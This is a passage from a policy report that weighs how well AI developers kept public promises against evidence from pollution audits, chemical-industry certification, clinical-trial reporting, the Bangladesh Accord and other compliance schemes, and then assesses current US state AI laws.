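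Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic interviewed the model and then did more than it had promised by keeping it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. Anthropic also set up a blog for the model's writing because its interview responses had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Subscribers attached to Opus 3 could keep using it, whereas those attached to GPT-4o lost it in ChatGPT after 15 days.

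Anthropic reports that it kept its promise for Opus 3. It also took extra steps that it did not commit to repeating for every model. The basic promises apply to later models, but they are very hard for outsiders to check because the weights sit on Anthropic's servers and the company promised to preserve the interview reports, not to publish them. If Anthropic retires a model without mentioning an interview, outsiders can't tell whether staff skipped it or kept the record private. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by publishing, for each retired model, the date of the interview and confirmation that it still holds the weights.

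### How the five promises compare

| Promise | What the company delivered | Outside evidence on whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Media Manager | Nothing by the deadline | None, as there was nothing to test |
| Notice for GPT-4o | 15 days | The dates are public, but "plenty" has no agreed meaning |
| Parental controls | The controls, on time | Two tests in November 2025, both of which found faults |
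| Tumbler Ridge | Better detection, by OpenAI's account | None published |
| Retired Claude models | The full process for Opus 3, by Anthropic's account | Users can see that Opus 3 remained available, but not the stored weights |

The companies took some action on four of the five promises, which is a low bar, and for two of those four the evidence comes largely from the company itself. The parental controls are the only new feature that clearly arrived on time and the only one outsiders have tested for whether it protects anyone. The testers found that parents waited a day or more for a warning. Companies therefore delivered something more often than anyone showed that it worked, but five cases are too few to establish how much more often.

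Each of these cases drew attention because many people were angry, grieving or attached to a product, so they aren't a random sample. A promise that a company quietly kept would be less likely to appear in the news, but one it quietly dropped might not appear either, so the bias could run in either direction. Four of the five promises came from OpenAI, whose products reach hundreds of millions of people. Comparing its most visible disputes with a single promise by Anthropic can't show which company is more reliable.

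The cases are most alike in how little the affected people could do to get an answer. No creator could require OpenAI to say whether anyone was still building Media Manager, and parents have no right to know how long the company's alerts usually take. Canada's AI minister obtained access for a government institute, but only because OpenAI agreed. British Columbia went to court after its request for records was refused, and Florida and California have gone to court over other complaints.

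A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it is slow and may settle a different question. The court in California has to consider whether OpenAI was negligent before the shooting, and could decide that without finding out whether the company kept the promises it made afterwards. However, the province has also asked for an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. A coroner's inquest in British Columbia will also consider the role of AI, but Sharma could only say that she hoped OpenAI would take part. Prime Minister Mark Carney has said that Parliament will address AI safety, without making clear whether he meant a bill the government had already proposed (Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

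Software developers, who are outside the five promises, received the most precise terms. OpenAI commits in writing to give them at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, with exceptions spelled out in advance. Developers can switch suppliers if one keeps breaking their products, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to be specific. Bereaved families and artists whose work is already in a training set have no comparable leverage.

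## Does independent checking raise compliance?

People affected by an AI product usually have to take the developer's word that it kept its promises. Other industries have tried outside checks, with mixed results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, false reports fell by about 80% and factories polluted less after researchers changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid. But when the American chemical industry made outside certification compulsory for members of its safety programme, two studies found no clear effect on emissions or accidents.

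### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times a year, sample the plant's air and water, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. Even so, some auditors evidently weren't taking all the required samples, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit and the full set of samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

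The strongest evidence on how to fix this comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

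Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. Plants could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one, so auditors stopped gaining business from a reputation for leniency.

Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant couldn't make payment depend on a good result. The fee covered the cost of the work.

Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. An auditor who invented a reading now risked being caught, so a plant that wanted a false report would have had to offer a larger bribe.

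In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The higher fee, the re-checks and the random assignment of auditors would each have been weak without the others. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and still made up readings if nobody re-checked them. Re-checks would have done less if plants had still chosen their auditors, because plants would have kept hiring lenient ones. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old fee, they could not have afforded to do the sampling.

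The re-checks showed that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants under the new rules. A switch to more honest auditors therefore can't explain the change.

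The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. There is good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations.

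The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator was also most likely to act against these plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

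Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The bonus may have contributed, because reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped just as accuracy pay began, but the researchers did not randomise that change. The experiment lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that auditors and re-checkers might eventually have colluded. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

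### Certification in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 to improve the industry's poor public image. Members promised to follow codes of environmental and safety practice, but at first the programme had no explicit sanctions for breaking them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains why that was a problem. The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to let the others do the work. A voluntary programme may also attract companies that want its good name more than they want to improve.

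King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found no sign that members improved faster than other chemical companies, and concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but attributed this mostly to public pressure and more efficient production.

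From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' emissions with those of chemical plants outside the programme. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either.

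Both results count against the idea that the programme had lacked only outside certification. They don't prove that certification did nothing, since an average can hide improvements at some plants, and a small effect is hard to detect.

A likely explanation is that the certifiers examined the wrong thing. The industry had moved to a management system, and a company can have sound procedures and good records without cutting its emissions. In Gujarat, the auditors measured the pollution itself, and the results went to a regulator with real powers. Andrew King had argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes need impartial checks and outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of regulation. Certification provided a check without necessarily adding that pressure.

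### What makes inspectors report more

Clothing brands and other large buyers send auditors into their suppliers' factories to look for breaches of labour standards. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified under a respected labour standard weeks earlier. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) recounts the case and analyses nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing firm at almost 6,000 suppliers to find out what makes inspectors report more violations.

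| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported (average 6.5) |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| A member of the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken nine training courses, not two | 1 more |
| The team was all women, not all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, not all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
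| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so differences between good and bad factories shouldn't explain these results. The auditing firm also told them that it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that the strictest auditors went to the worst factories. But unlike Duflo and colleagues, the researchers had no second measurement to compare with the auditors' reports. A longer list of violations probably reflects a more thorough audit, but it could also include more trivial complaints.

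Who paid the auditors mattered in the factories, as it did in Gujarat, but payment by the supplier was associated with a drop of only 8%. Changing who pays and nothing else may therefore achieve much less than the Gujarat package did. Training auditors may be easier, and it doesn't require changing who hires them. Courses in auditing skills made a significant difference, but postgraduate degrees did not.

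Violations also fell with each successive audit. A factory's fourth audit found 2.8 fewer violations than its first, after allowing for the other factors. Factories may have fixed their problems or learned to hide them, and the count doesn't show which. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016), also by the same researchers, says it is unclear whether systems that companies set up to protect their reputations can raise labour standards. It finds that monitoring is associated with improvement only under some conditions.

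### Shut out of the soy market

In the Amazon, buyers imposed the penalty. After a Greenpeace campaign threatened their reputations, soy traders agreed in 2006 not to buy soy from newly deforested land, later defined as land cleared after July 2008. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that participating traders bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy. They shared a single satellite monitoring system and applied the rule to whole farms, so a farmer who planted soy on newly cleared land couldn't sell them soy from the rest of the farm either.

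Before the moratorium, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon directly replaced forest. Afterwards the share fell almost to zero, even though the area planted with soy more than tripled. Rausch and colleagues estimate, without an experiment, that deforestation in areas at risk from soy was 35% lower over the first decade than it would have been without the moratorium. Brazil was also strengthening its public policies during those years, and some clearing may have moved to other regions, such as the Cerrado savanna. WWF's Swiss branch funded the study, and its Brazilian branch took part in the court case over the moratorium.

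Farmers objected that the moratorium was stricter than the law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land. Two farmers' associations told Dialogue Earth that the moratorium limited production and the state's ability to set its own rules. Rausch and colleagues reply that the cost to farmers was low. They found no systematic difference in the prices farmers received inside and outside the moratorium's area, and calculated that soy farmers could have expanded by nearly 20% on land already eligible.

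The objections prevailed politically. Mato Grosso and other soy-producing states withdrew tax benefits from companies whose environmental rules went beyond the law, and the major traders left the soy moratorium in January 2026. By July, no company remained on its list of signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

On 12 August, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws but also ruled that the moratorium was constitutional (Sá Pessoa, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, 2026). The ruling also ended the other court cases and the antitrust proceedings over the agreement (O Tempo, *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça*, 2026). Traders could therefore revive the moratorium, but the states could again penalise them for it. The traders' association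 welcomed the decision but referred to the agreement in the past tense. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the moratorium as abandoned. Rausch and colleagues expect its end to cause about 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, with a wide margin of error.

The collapse came when traders stopped refusing the soy because refusing it cost them tax breaks. Monitoring had not failed, since satellites could still detect new clearings. The soy industry now favours stronger enforcement of Brazil's forest law. One model is a protocol run by federal prosecutors, under which companies hire auditors to check a sample of their purchases. Having companies hire their own auditors would bring back the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

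### Which checks could work on AI promises

An outside check covers only what the standard requires. The yearly review of Anthropic's procedures could therefore miss a poor outcome, as certifiers in the chemical industry may have. New York's bias audits of hiring software have a similar limit, since they don't test whether the software assesses candidates well. Anthropic also chooses its reviewers, as plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. The Gujarat results are a reason not to rely on the reviewers' professional standards alone, though this arrangement doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewers are lenient.

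Checkers also need access. A satellite can photograph a farm without the owner's permission, and Gujarat's regulator could support visits to factories. But much of the evidence on whether AI developers keep their promises is internal, so even an outside assessor whom the company lets in sees only what their agreement allows.

Companies prepare for tests they know about. Factories usually get several weeks' notice of a labour audit. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both sets of rules, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. A developer that knows the test prompts can prepare for them in the same way. Re-checks at random times might help, though the weak result for unannounced factory visits suggests that surprise alone may not add much.

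Random assignment, central payment and better training could help with almost any promise, even one that contains no number, because they change who does the checking and what that person stands to gain. But re-checks and accuracy bonuses need something that two people can measure separately and compare, such as the concentration of a pollutant. The soy moratorium depended on whether someone had cleared a piece of land after July 2008, which was a visible event with a date.

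Some AI promises can also be checked by having two people measure the same thing. Two testers could separately time how long OpenAI takes to alert a parent, or count how often Grok edits a photograph to undress the person in it. A large gap between their results would suggest that one of them had been careless or dishonest. Other promises can't be measured this way. OpenAI said it would give more weight to its expert testers' impressions, and Google promised to reassess models with "meaningful new capabilities". Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether either company had done so, so a bonus for agreeing with the re-checker would reward reviewers for guessing the re-checker's opinion.

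Developers could make some of these promises measurable by adding a number, such as a minimum notice period or a rise in test scores that triggers a new assessment. Someone will still have to judge whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Who chooses and pays the reviewer matters even more for promises that depend on judgement, because nobody can expose a lenient reviewer by repeating a measurement.

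## Do deadlines, duties to reply and penalties raise compliance?

A company found to have broken its word may still do nothing about it. Deadlines, duties to reply and penalties are meant to press companies to act, but their record is uneven. American law allows heavy daily fines for withholding clinical trial results, yet sponsors reported on time for only 41% of the trials due by September 2019. When the regulator wrote to individual sponsors about particular trials, they typically posted the results within about three weeks. Drug companies have a better record on follow-up studies they agreed to than on those the law requires. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh, clothing brands signed a binding agreement, and their suppliers made most of the repairs, though often late.

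### Publishing the results of clinical trials

A company that finds its drug doesn't work has a reason to keep the result to itself. A 2007 American law therefore requires the sponsors of many trials (the companies, universities or agencies in charge) to post results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. Results are due within a year after researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can seek fines of up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2,200 sponsors*. At that rate, a sponsor that was a year late with one trial could owe about $5.5 million.

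For a decade, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which clinical trials were legally required to report results. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled the question, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, identified 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of them, including 40.9% on time. The share reported on time had not risen since July 2018.

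The clearer rule may have helped, but it is hard to tell how much. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) found that sponsors reported results for only 13.4% of trials within a year. DeVito and colleagues point out that the earlier study included trials the law did not cover, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Outsiders can measure compliance with the law on reporting clinical trial results far better than compliance with New York's law on hiring software. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, so outsiders can see from the register who will owe results long before they are due. The law also holds sponsors to the information they entered, so a sponsor can't excuse a missing report by saying its entry was out of date.

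The deadline clearly influenced when sponsors reported. Submissions rose sharply as the due date approached, especially from companies. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. The deadline seems to have had the most effect on sponsors that already intended to comply.

Sponsors with the most registered trials also did much better than those with the fewest, and companies did better than universities. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. An official audit in 2022 concluded that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, had not ensured that the trials it funded complied. NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about possible violations, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

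Many results are still missing. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the register. The share in the 2019 data was 36.2%, but the FDA used its own method of identifying trials, so the drop may not be real. Even a real drop would not show whether sponsors had become more punctual. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit.

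Sponsors complied much more often when they needed something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind the approval of neuropsychiatric drugs. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements, and for all 41 that came under them. Part of that increase was inevitable, because the register had no section for results until 2008. But companies also published more of the trials with disappointing results, leaving 10 of 29 unpublished before the law and none of six afterwards. This is a before-and-after comparison with small numbers. The result fits the pattern among the Eastern Cape fuel companies that needed repeated permits.

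### Warnings without fines

The FDA usually starts with a preliminary notice, which identifies the trial and warns the sponsor that the agency will review it further after 30 days. It may then send a formal notice of noncompliance before seeking a fine. By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* reported that the agency's website showed no fines in the previous five years.

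Preliminary notices seem to work well on the sponsors that receive them. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* describes 58 notices that Ramachandran and colleagues obtained through a freedom of information request. All but one were about results that appeared to be missing. Sponsors took a median of three weeks to post results after receiving a notice, according to CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says*.

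The study compared sponsors only before and after the notice, with no comparison group of similar sponsors that received none. The evidence is still fairly persuasive, because the trials were already late and it is unlikely that so many sponsors were about to report anyway. But the study can't establish whether the same letter would work on the thousands of sponsors the FDA has not written to, since the agency chose which cases to pursue.

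Some sponsors still don't submit trial results after a direct warning. Morgan Lewis' *ClinicalTrials.gov recent action may signal increased attention from FDA on trial data* (2025) describes an organisation that received a letter in September 2023 and still had not submitted its results after "extensive" correspondence. The FDA then sent a formal notice giving it another 30 days. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent more letters in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex.

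Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to enforce the law more strongly and publish its preliminary notices. The FDA (2024) replied that it took its enforcement role seriously. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the notices but refused to commit to imposing fines, citing its discretion.

There is a case for that discretion, since the FDA has limited staff and a letter that produces results in three weeks costs less than a legal dispute. But the agency has not always used its few letters where they mattered most. UAEM's *Analyzing delays and enforcement challenges in FDA clinical trial reporting oversight* reviewed 32 cases and found that the FDA applied its own risk criteria inconsistently. One formal notice, for example, concerned a trial of a treatment for rosacea, a skin condition.

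On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, over ten times as many trials as it had covered with preliminary notices in 13 years. The reminders were milder than the notices and asked for voluntary compliance before the agency considered further action. Because they all went out on one day, any later rise in reporting could have another cause. If the FDA had sent them in random order over several months, it could have compared sponsors that had received a reminder with those that had not yet received one.

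### What a public tracker adds

The FDA does not publicly track who complies, so researchers at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science do. *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* lists late trials by sponsor, shows how many days each is overdue, and ranks the sponsors. It also compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has collected.

There is little evidence that public auditing changes behaviour. DeVito and colleagues opened their method to public review in February 2018 and checked the trial register every month from March. The share of trials reported on time stayed flat from July 2018 until at least September 2019. Publicity could still have prevented a decline, since the study had no comparison group. The researchers concluded only that open auditing "may help" until regulators enforce the law.

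European Union rules also make clinical trial sponsors liable to fines, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that results remain sparse. Of the trials completed in France in 2021, private sponsors had made results available within three years for 69% of theirs, and public sponsors for only 21%.

### Studying a drug after approval

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company keeps studying it, which is close to an AI developer's promise to reassess a model after release. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes a case where this went badly wrong, that of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. Agency experts opposed its approval, partly because the manufacturer had supplied limited safety data. The FDA approved it in 2021 and required a further safety study of 300 patients,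 which had enrolled 21 by the autumn of 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, one of the risks the study was supposed to examine. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing its approval.

The law requires some follow-up studies, while companies agree to others in writing without being legally obliged to. Figures in FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* suggest that the required studies go less well, even though the FDA can penalise companies that neglect them.

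| Status in September 2024 | Required studies | Agreed studies |
|---|---|---|
| Open studies that were on schedule | 70% | 80% |
| Studies set in fiscal 2018: fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Studies set in fiscal 2018: delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Studies set in fiscal 2018: released | 20% | 13% |

"Fulfilled" means the FDA accepted the final report. "Released" means it excused the company, for example because the study was no longer feasible. The remaining studies from 2018 had not started, were in progress, or were awaiting the FDA's decision.

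Required studies were on schedule less often than agreed ones, but they include many trials in children, which are often hard to run and may have to wait for safety data from adults. Only 59% of the open paediatric studies were on schedule, and leaving them out raises the rate for required studies from 70% to 77%, which closes most of the gap. The rest could reflect the kind of work involved, or companies agreeing more readily to studies they expected to finish. Applicants in New Zealand likewise did better on conditions they had proposed themselves. The comparison is only an association, so it does not show that legal duties make companies less diligent. It also does not support the idea that a legal duty is enough to ensure compliance.

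One group of required studies did better than the agreed ones. Under "accelerated approval", the FDA lets a company sell a promising drug before there is firm proof that it benefits patients. The company must then confirm the benefit and report on its progress about every six months. It can lose the approval if the confirming study fails. Of these studies, 83% were on schedule. With only 113 studies, the lead over the agreed ones could be chance, but it fits the idea that frequent reporting and the risk of losing approval keep companies on schedule.

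The FDA's definition of "delayed" is also strict. The agency generally judges a study against its original timetable, even when it has accepted that the company needs more time. Companies can have good reasons for delay, such as difficulty recruiting patients for a drug that doctors already prescribe. But "on schedule" includes studies that weren't yet due to start, so a study can be on schedule without having made any progress.

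Drug companies eventually finish many postmarketing studies, but often late. RAPS' *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports on research that followed 88 trials assigned at approval. Companies had completed 76 of them and published results from 67 of those. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that companies reported results for 22 of 23 agreed trials that had ended, but most missed the date in the FDA's approval letter, typically by about a year. Among trials of approved drugs conducted without an FDA requirement or agreement, *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found results for 68% of the 300 that had ended. A written agreement about a specific study may therefore help even without a penalty, though the groups are small and may differ in other ways.

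The longest record of follow-up covers a backlog of post-approval studies at the FDA. In 2007 Congress ordered the agency to review every outstanding study each year and report on them. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that 98% of the 1,636 studies then open had been closed by the end of 2024. Some were closed without being completed. In the larger of the two FDA centres involved, companies had fulfilled 72% of the studies and the agency had released them from 26%.

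Yearly reviews did not speed up delayed studies at first. The number of delayed studies barely changed between the first review and the third, from 225 to 223, while the number that companies had fulfilled rose from 209 to 701. Much of that rise came from the FDA working through final reports it had already received, which shows that regulators as well as companies can delay follow-through. The number of delayed studies fell below 100 only at the seventh review, and without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have ended anyway.

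### A duty to reply

Accident investigators and coroners often learn how to prevent a death but cannot make anyone act. Two systems address this by requiring a reply.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States and sends recommendations to regulators, companies and others, but it can't force them to comply. Federal law does require the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the department receives. The reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and explain any refusal. The board then judges whether the response is acceptable and publishes the recommendation's status. Each recommendation stays open until the board is satisfied or gives up. By the board's own count, recipients have acted acceptably on roughly four in five recommendations.

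In England and Wales, a coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must send a report to a person or organisation with the power to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to set out what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it will do nothing. There is no penalty for failing to reply, and the coroner has no power to check whether the recipient carried out its plans. Researchers at King's College London examined reports on maternal deaths from 2013 to 2023 and found published replies to fewer than half. Some organisations may have sent replies that were never published, so the actual reply rate may be higher.

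In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of organisations that had not replied. Researchers can use the lists to test whether naming prompts replies, by checking how soon each organisation replies after its name appears. An overall rise in replies would be weaker evidence, because publicity around the new policy could also prompt organisations that were never listed.

Both systems set a deadline and name who must answer, but the American board also judges the answer and keeps the case open, which may explain part of its better record. The difference in recipients may also contribute. The board deals repeatedly with a small number of transport agencies and companies, while coroners write to hospitals, prisons, care homes and ministries across the country. The two rates also measure different things, because an organisation can reply on time and then do nothing.

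Even a bare duty to reply would help the people affected by AI products. It would have required OpenAI to tell artists whether it was still building Media Manager, though not to finish the tool.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited two of its factories under a voluntary labour code, but such audits did not assess whether the building was structurally sound.

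The following month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It eventually covered more than 200 companies and about 1,600 factories. The Accord's engineers inspected each factory, then published its faults, the deadlines for repairing them and the progress of the repairs. Workers could complain about dangers confidentially and refuse unsafe work. The brands had to ensure that factories could afford the repairs, and they had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.

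The unions could also take a brand to arbitration if it failed to meet its obligations, and ask a court to enforce the award. They brought two cases in 2016, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair factories.

By the Accord's figures, factories had fixed about 85% of the faults found in the first inspections by the time the original agreement ended in 2018, and more than 90% a couple of years later. Most factories missed their original deadlines, and expensive work such as installing fire alarms and sprinklers tended to come last. Factory owners complained that brands demanded costly repairs without paying higher prices for clothes. The government and the industry also objected to foreign companies overseeing safety in Bangladesh. The Accord did not protect workers in factories that supplied none of its members.

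These repair rates are far higher than those under the earlier voluntary audits, but this compares the periods before and after the disaster. The disaster itself put brands, factories and the government under intense pressure, which would have led to some repairs even without a binding agreement.

The Accord is more closely comparable to the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival scheme set up by Walmart, Gap and other North American companies. The Alliance had no union signatories and gave unions no right to take members to arbitration. It reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. If both schemes' figures are roughly right, the Accord's arbitration clause can't be the main reason factories made repairs. Both groups of brands inspected buildings, published progress and cut off factories that refused to make repairs. The clause may have mattered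 more for making brands keep their own commitments, which factory repair rates don't measure.

### Is a likely penalty better than a large one?

The more successful of these arrangements set a task and a deadline for a named organisation, and let outsiders look up the status of each case. Those features make failures easy to see, but they don't guarantee compliance. By 2018, the American law on clinical trials required a one-year deadline, a single responsible sponsor and a public entry for every trial, yet sponsors reported fewer than half of the trials on time.

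The law lacked a realistic prospect of punishment. If a sponsor puts the chance of a $5.5 million fine at one in a thousand, the expected fine is $5,500, so a certain fine of $10,000 would deter it more. This is the usual argument for making penalties likely rather than large.

The evidence supports only part of that argument. The unused fines suggest that an unlikely penalty has little effect, however large it is. Sponsors' response to the FDA's preliminary notices suggests that individual attention matters. But a notice also makes a sponsor think the large fine is more likely, so the response can't show that the size of the fine is unimportant.

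Elsewhere, the penalties that worked were likely and severe. A Bangladeshi factory that refused to make repairs could lose the orders of every brand in the scheme. In the Gujarat audit experiment, the plants that cut pollution most were those the regulator was most likely to threaten with closure. That experiment is the only one of these cases with causal evidence, but it varied how auditors worked, not how heavily the regulator punished offenders.

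None of the cases isolates the effect of a small but certain penalty. A large company might pay such a penalty rather than publish a result, especially if publishing would cost it more, as it could for New York employers with unfavourable bias audits.

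## Do current AI laws and agreements include what has worked elsewhere?

AI developers now have legal duties as well as voluntary pledges, but these duties include only some of what has worked in other industries. The schemes with the best records set a date for each task, used checkers the company did not control, published their findings, and carried a penalty that was likely as well as severe. Because AI companies write their own rules, something also needs to stop them from quietly changing their promises. Affected people also need a way to get an answer. California, New York and Illinois all set deadlines for documents, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028, and none gives affected people a right to a reply.

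| Feature | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Signed September 2026, voluntary |
| Dated duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since December 2026 |
| Checker the company does not control | None | None | Partly: the company hires an independent auditor | Partly: the company hires an outside auditor |
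| Published findings | The company's own summaries | The company's own summaries | Company summaries and a redacted audit report | None in the four commitments |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Barrier to quiet rewriting | The company must publish changes and its reasons within 30 days | The company must update its framework after a material change | The company must keep its framework up to date | None in the four commitments |
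| Route for affected people | A way to contact the company | Contact details | Contact details | None in the four commitments |

### Company rules with legal force

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company chooses the rules in its framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking them.

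SB 53 makes some voluntary pledges enforceable without settling what they should contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes "a very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by writing a precise rule than a vague one. OpenAI's disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and its missing risk tiers both depend on how much discretion the company left itself.

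Most of the deadlines in SB 53 apply to documents. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and must review its framework every year, but it has no deadline for retesting a released model that hasn't changed. The developer also decides, by a method described in its framework, whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Google made this kind of judgement about Deep Think. A developer could make a promise of regular retesting enforceable by putting it in its framework, but the law doesn't require this.

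A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a rule quietly, but the company doesn't need anyone's approval and may announce the change after it has taken effect. The requirement also doesn't cover commitments outside the framework, such as the promise to pause that Anthropic put in a separate policy.

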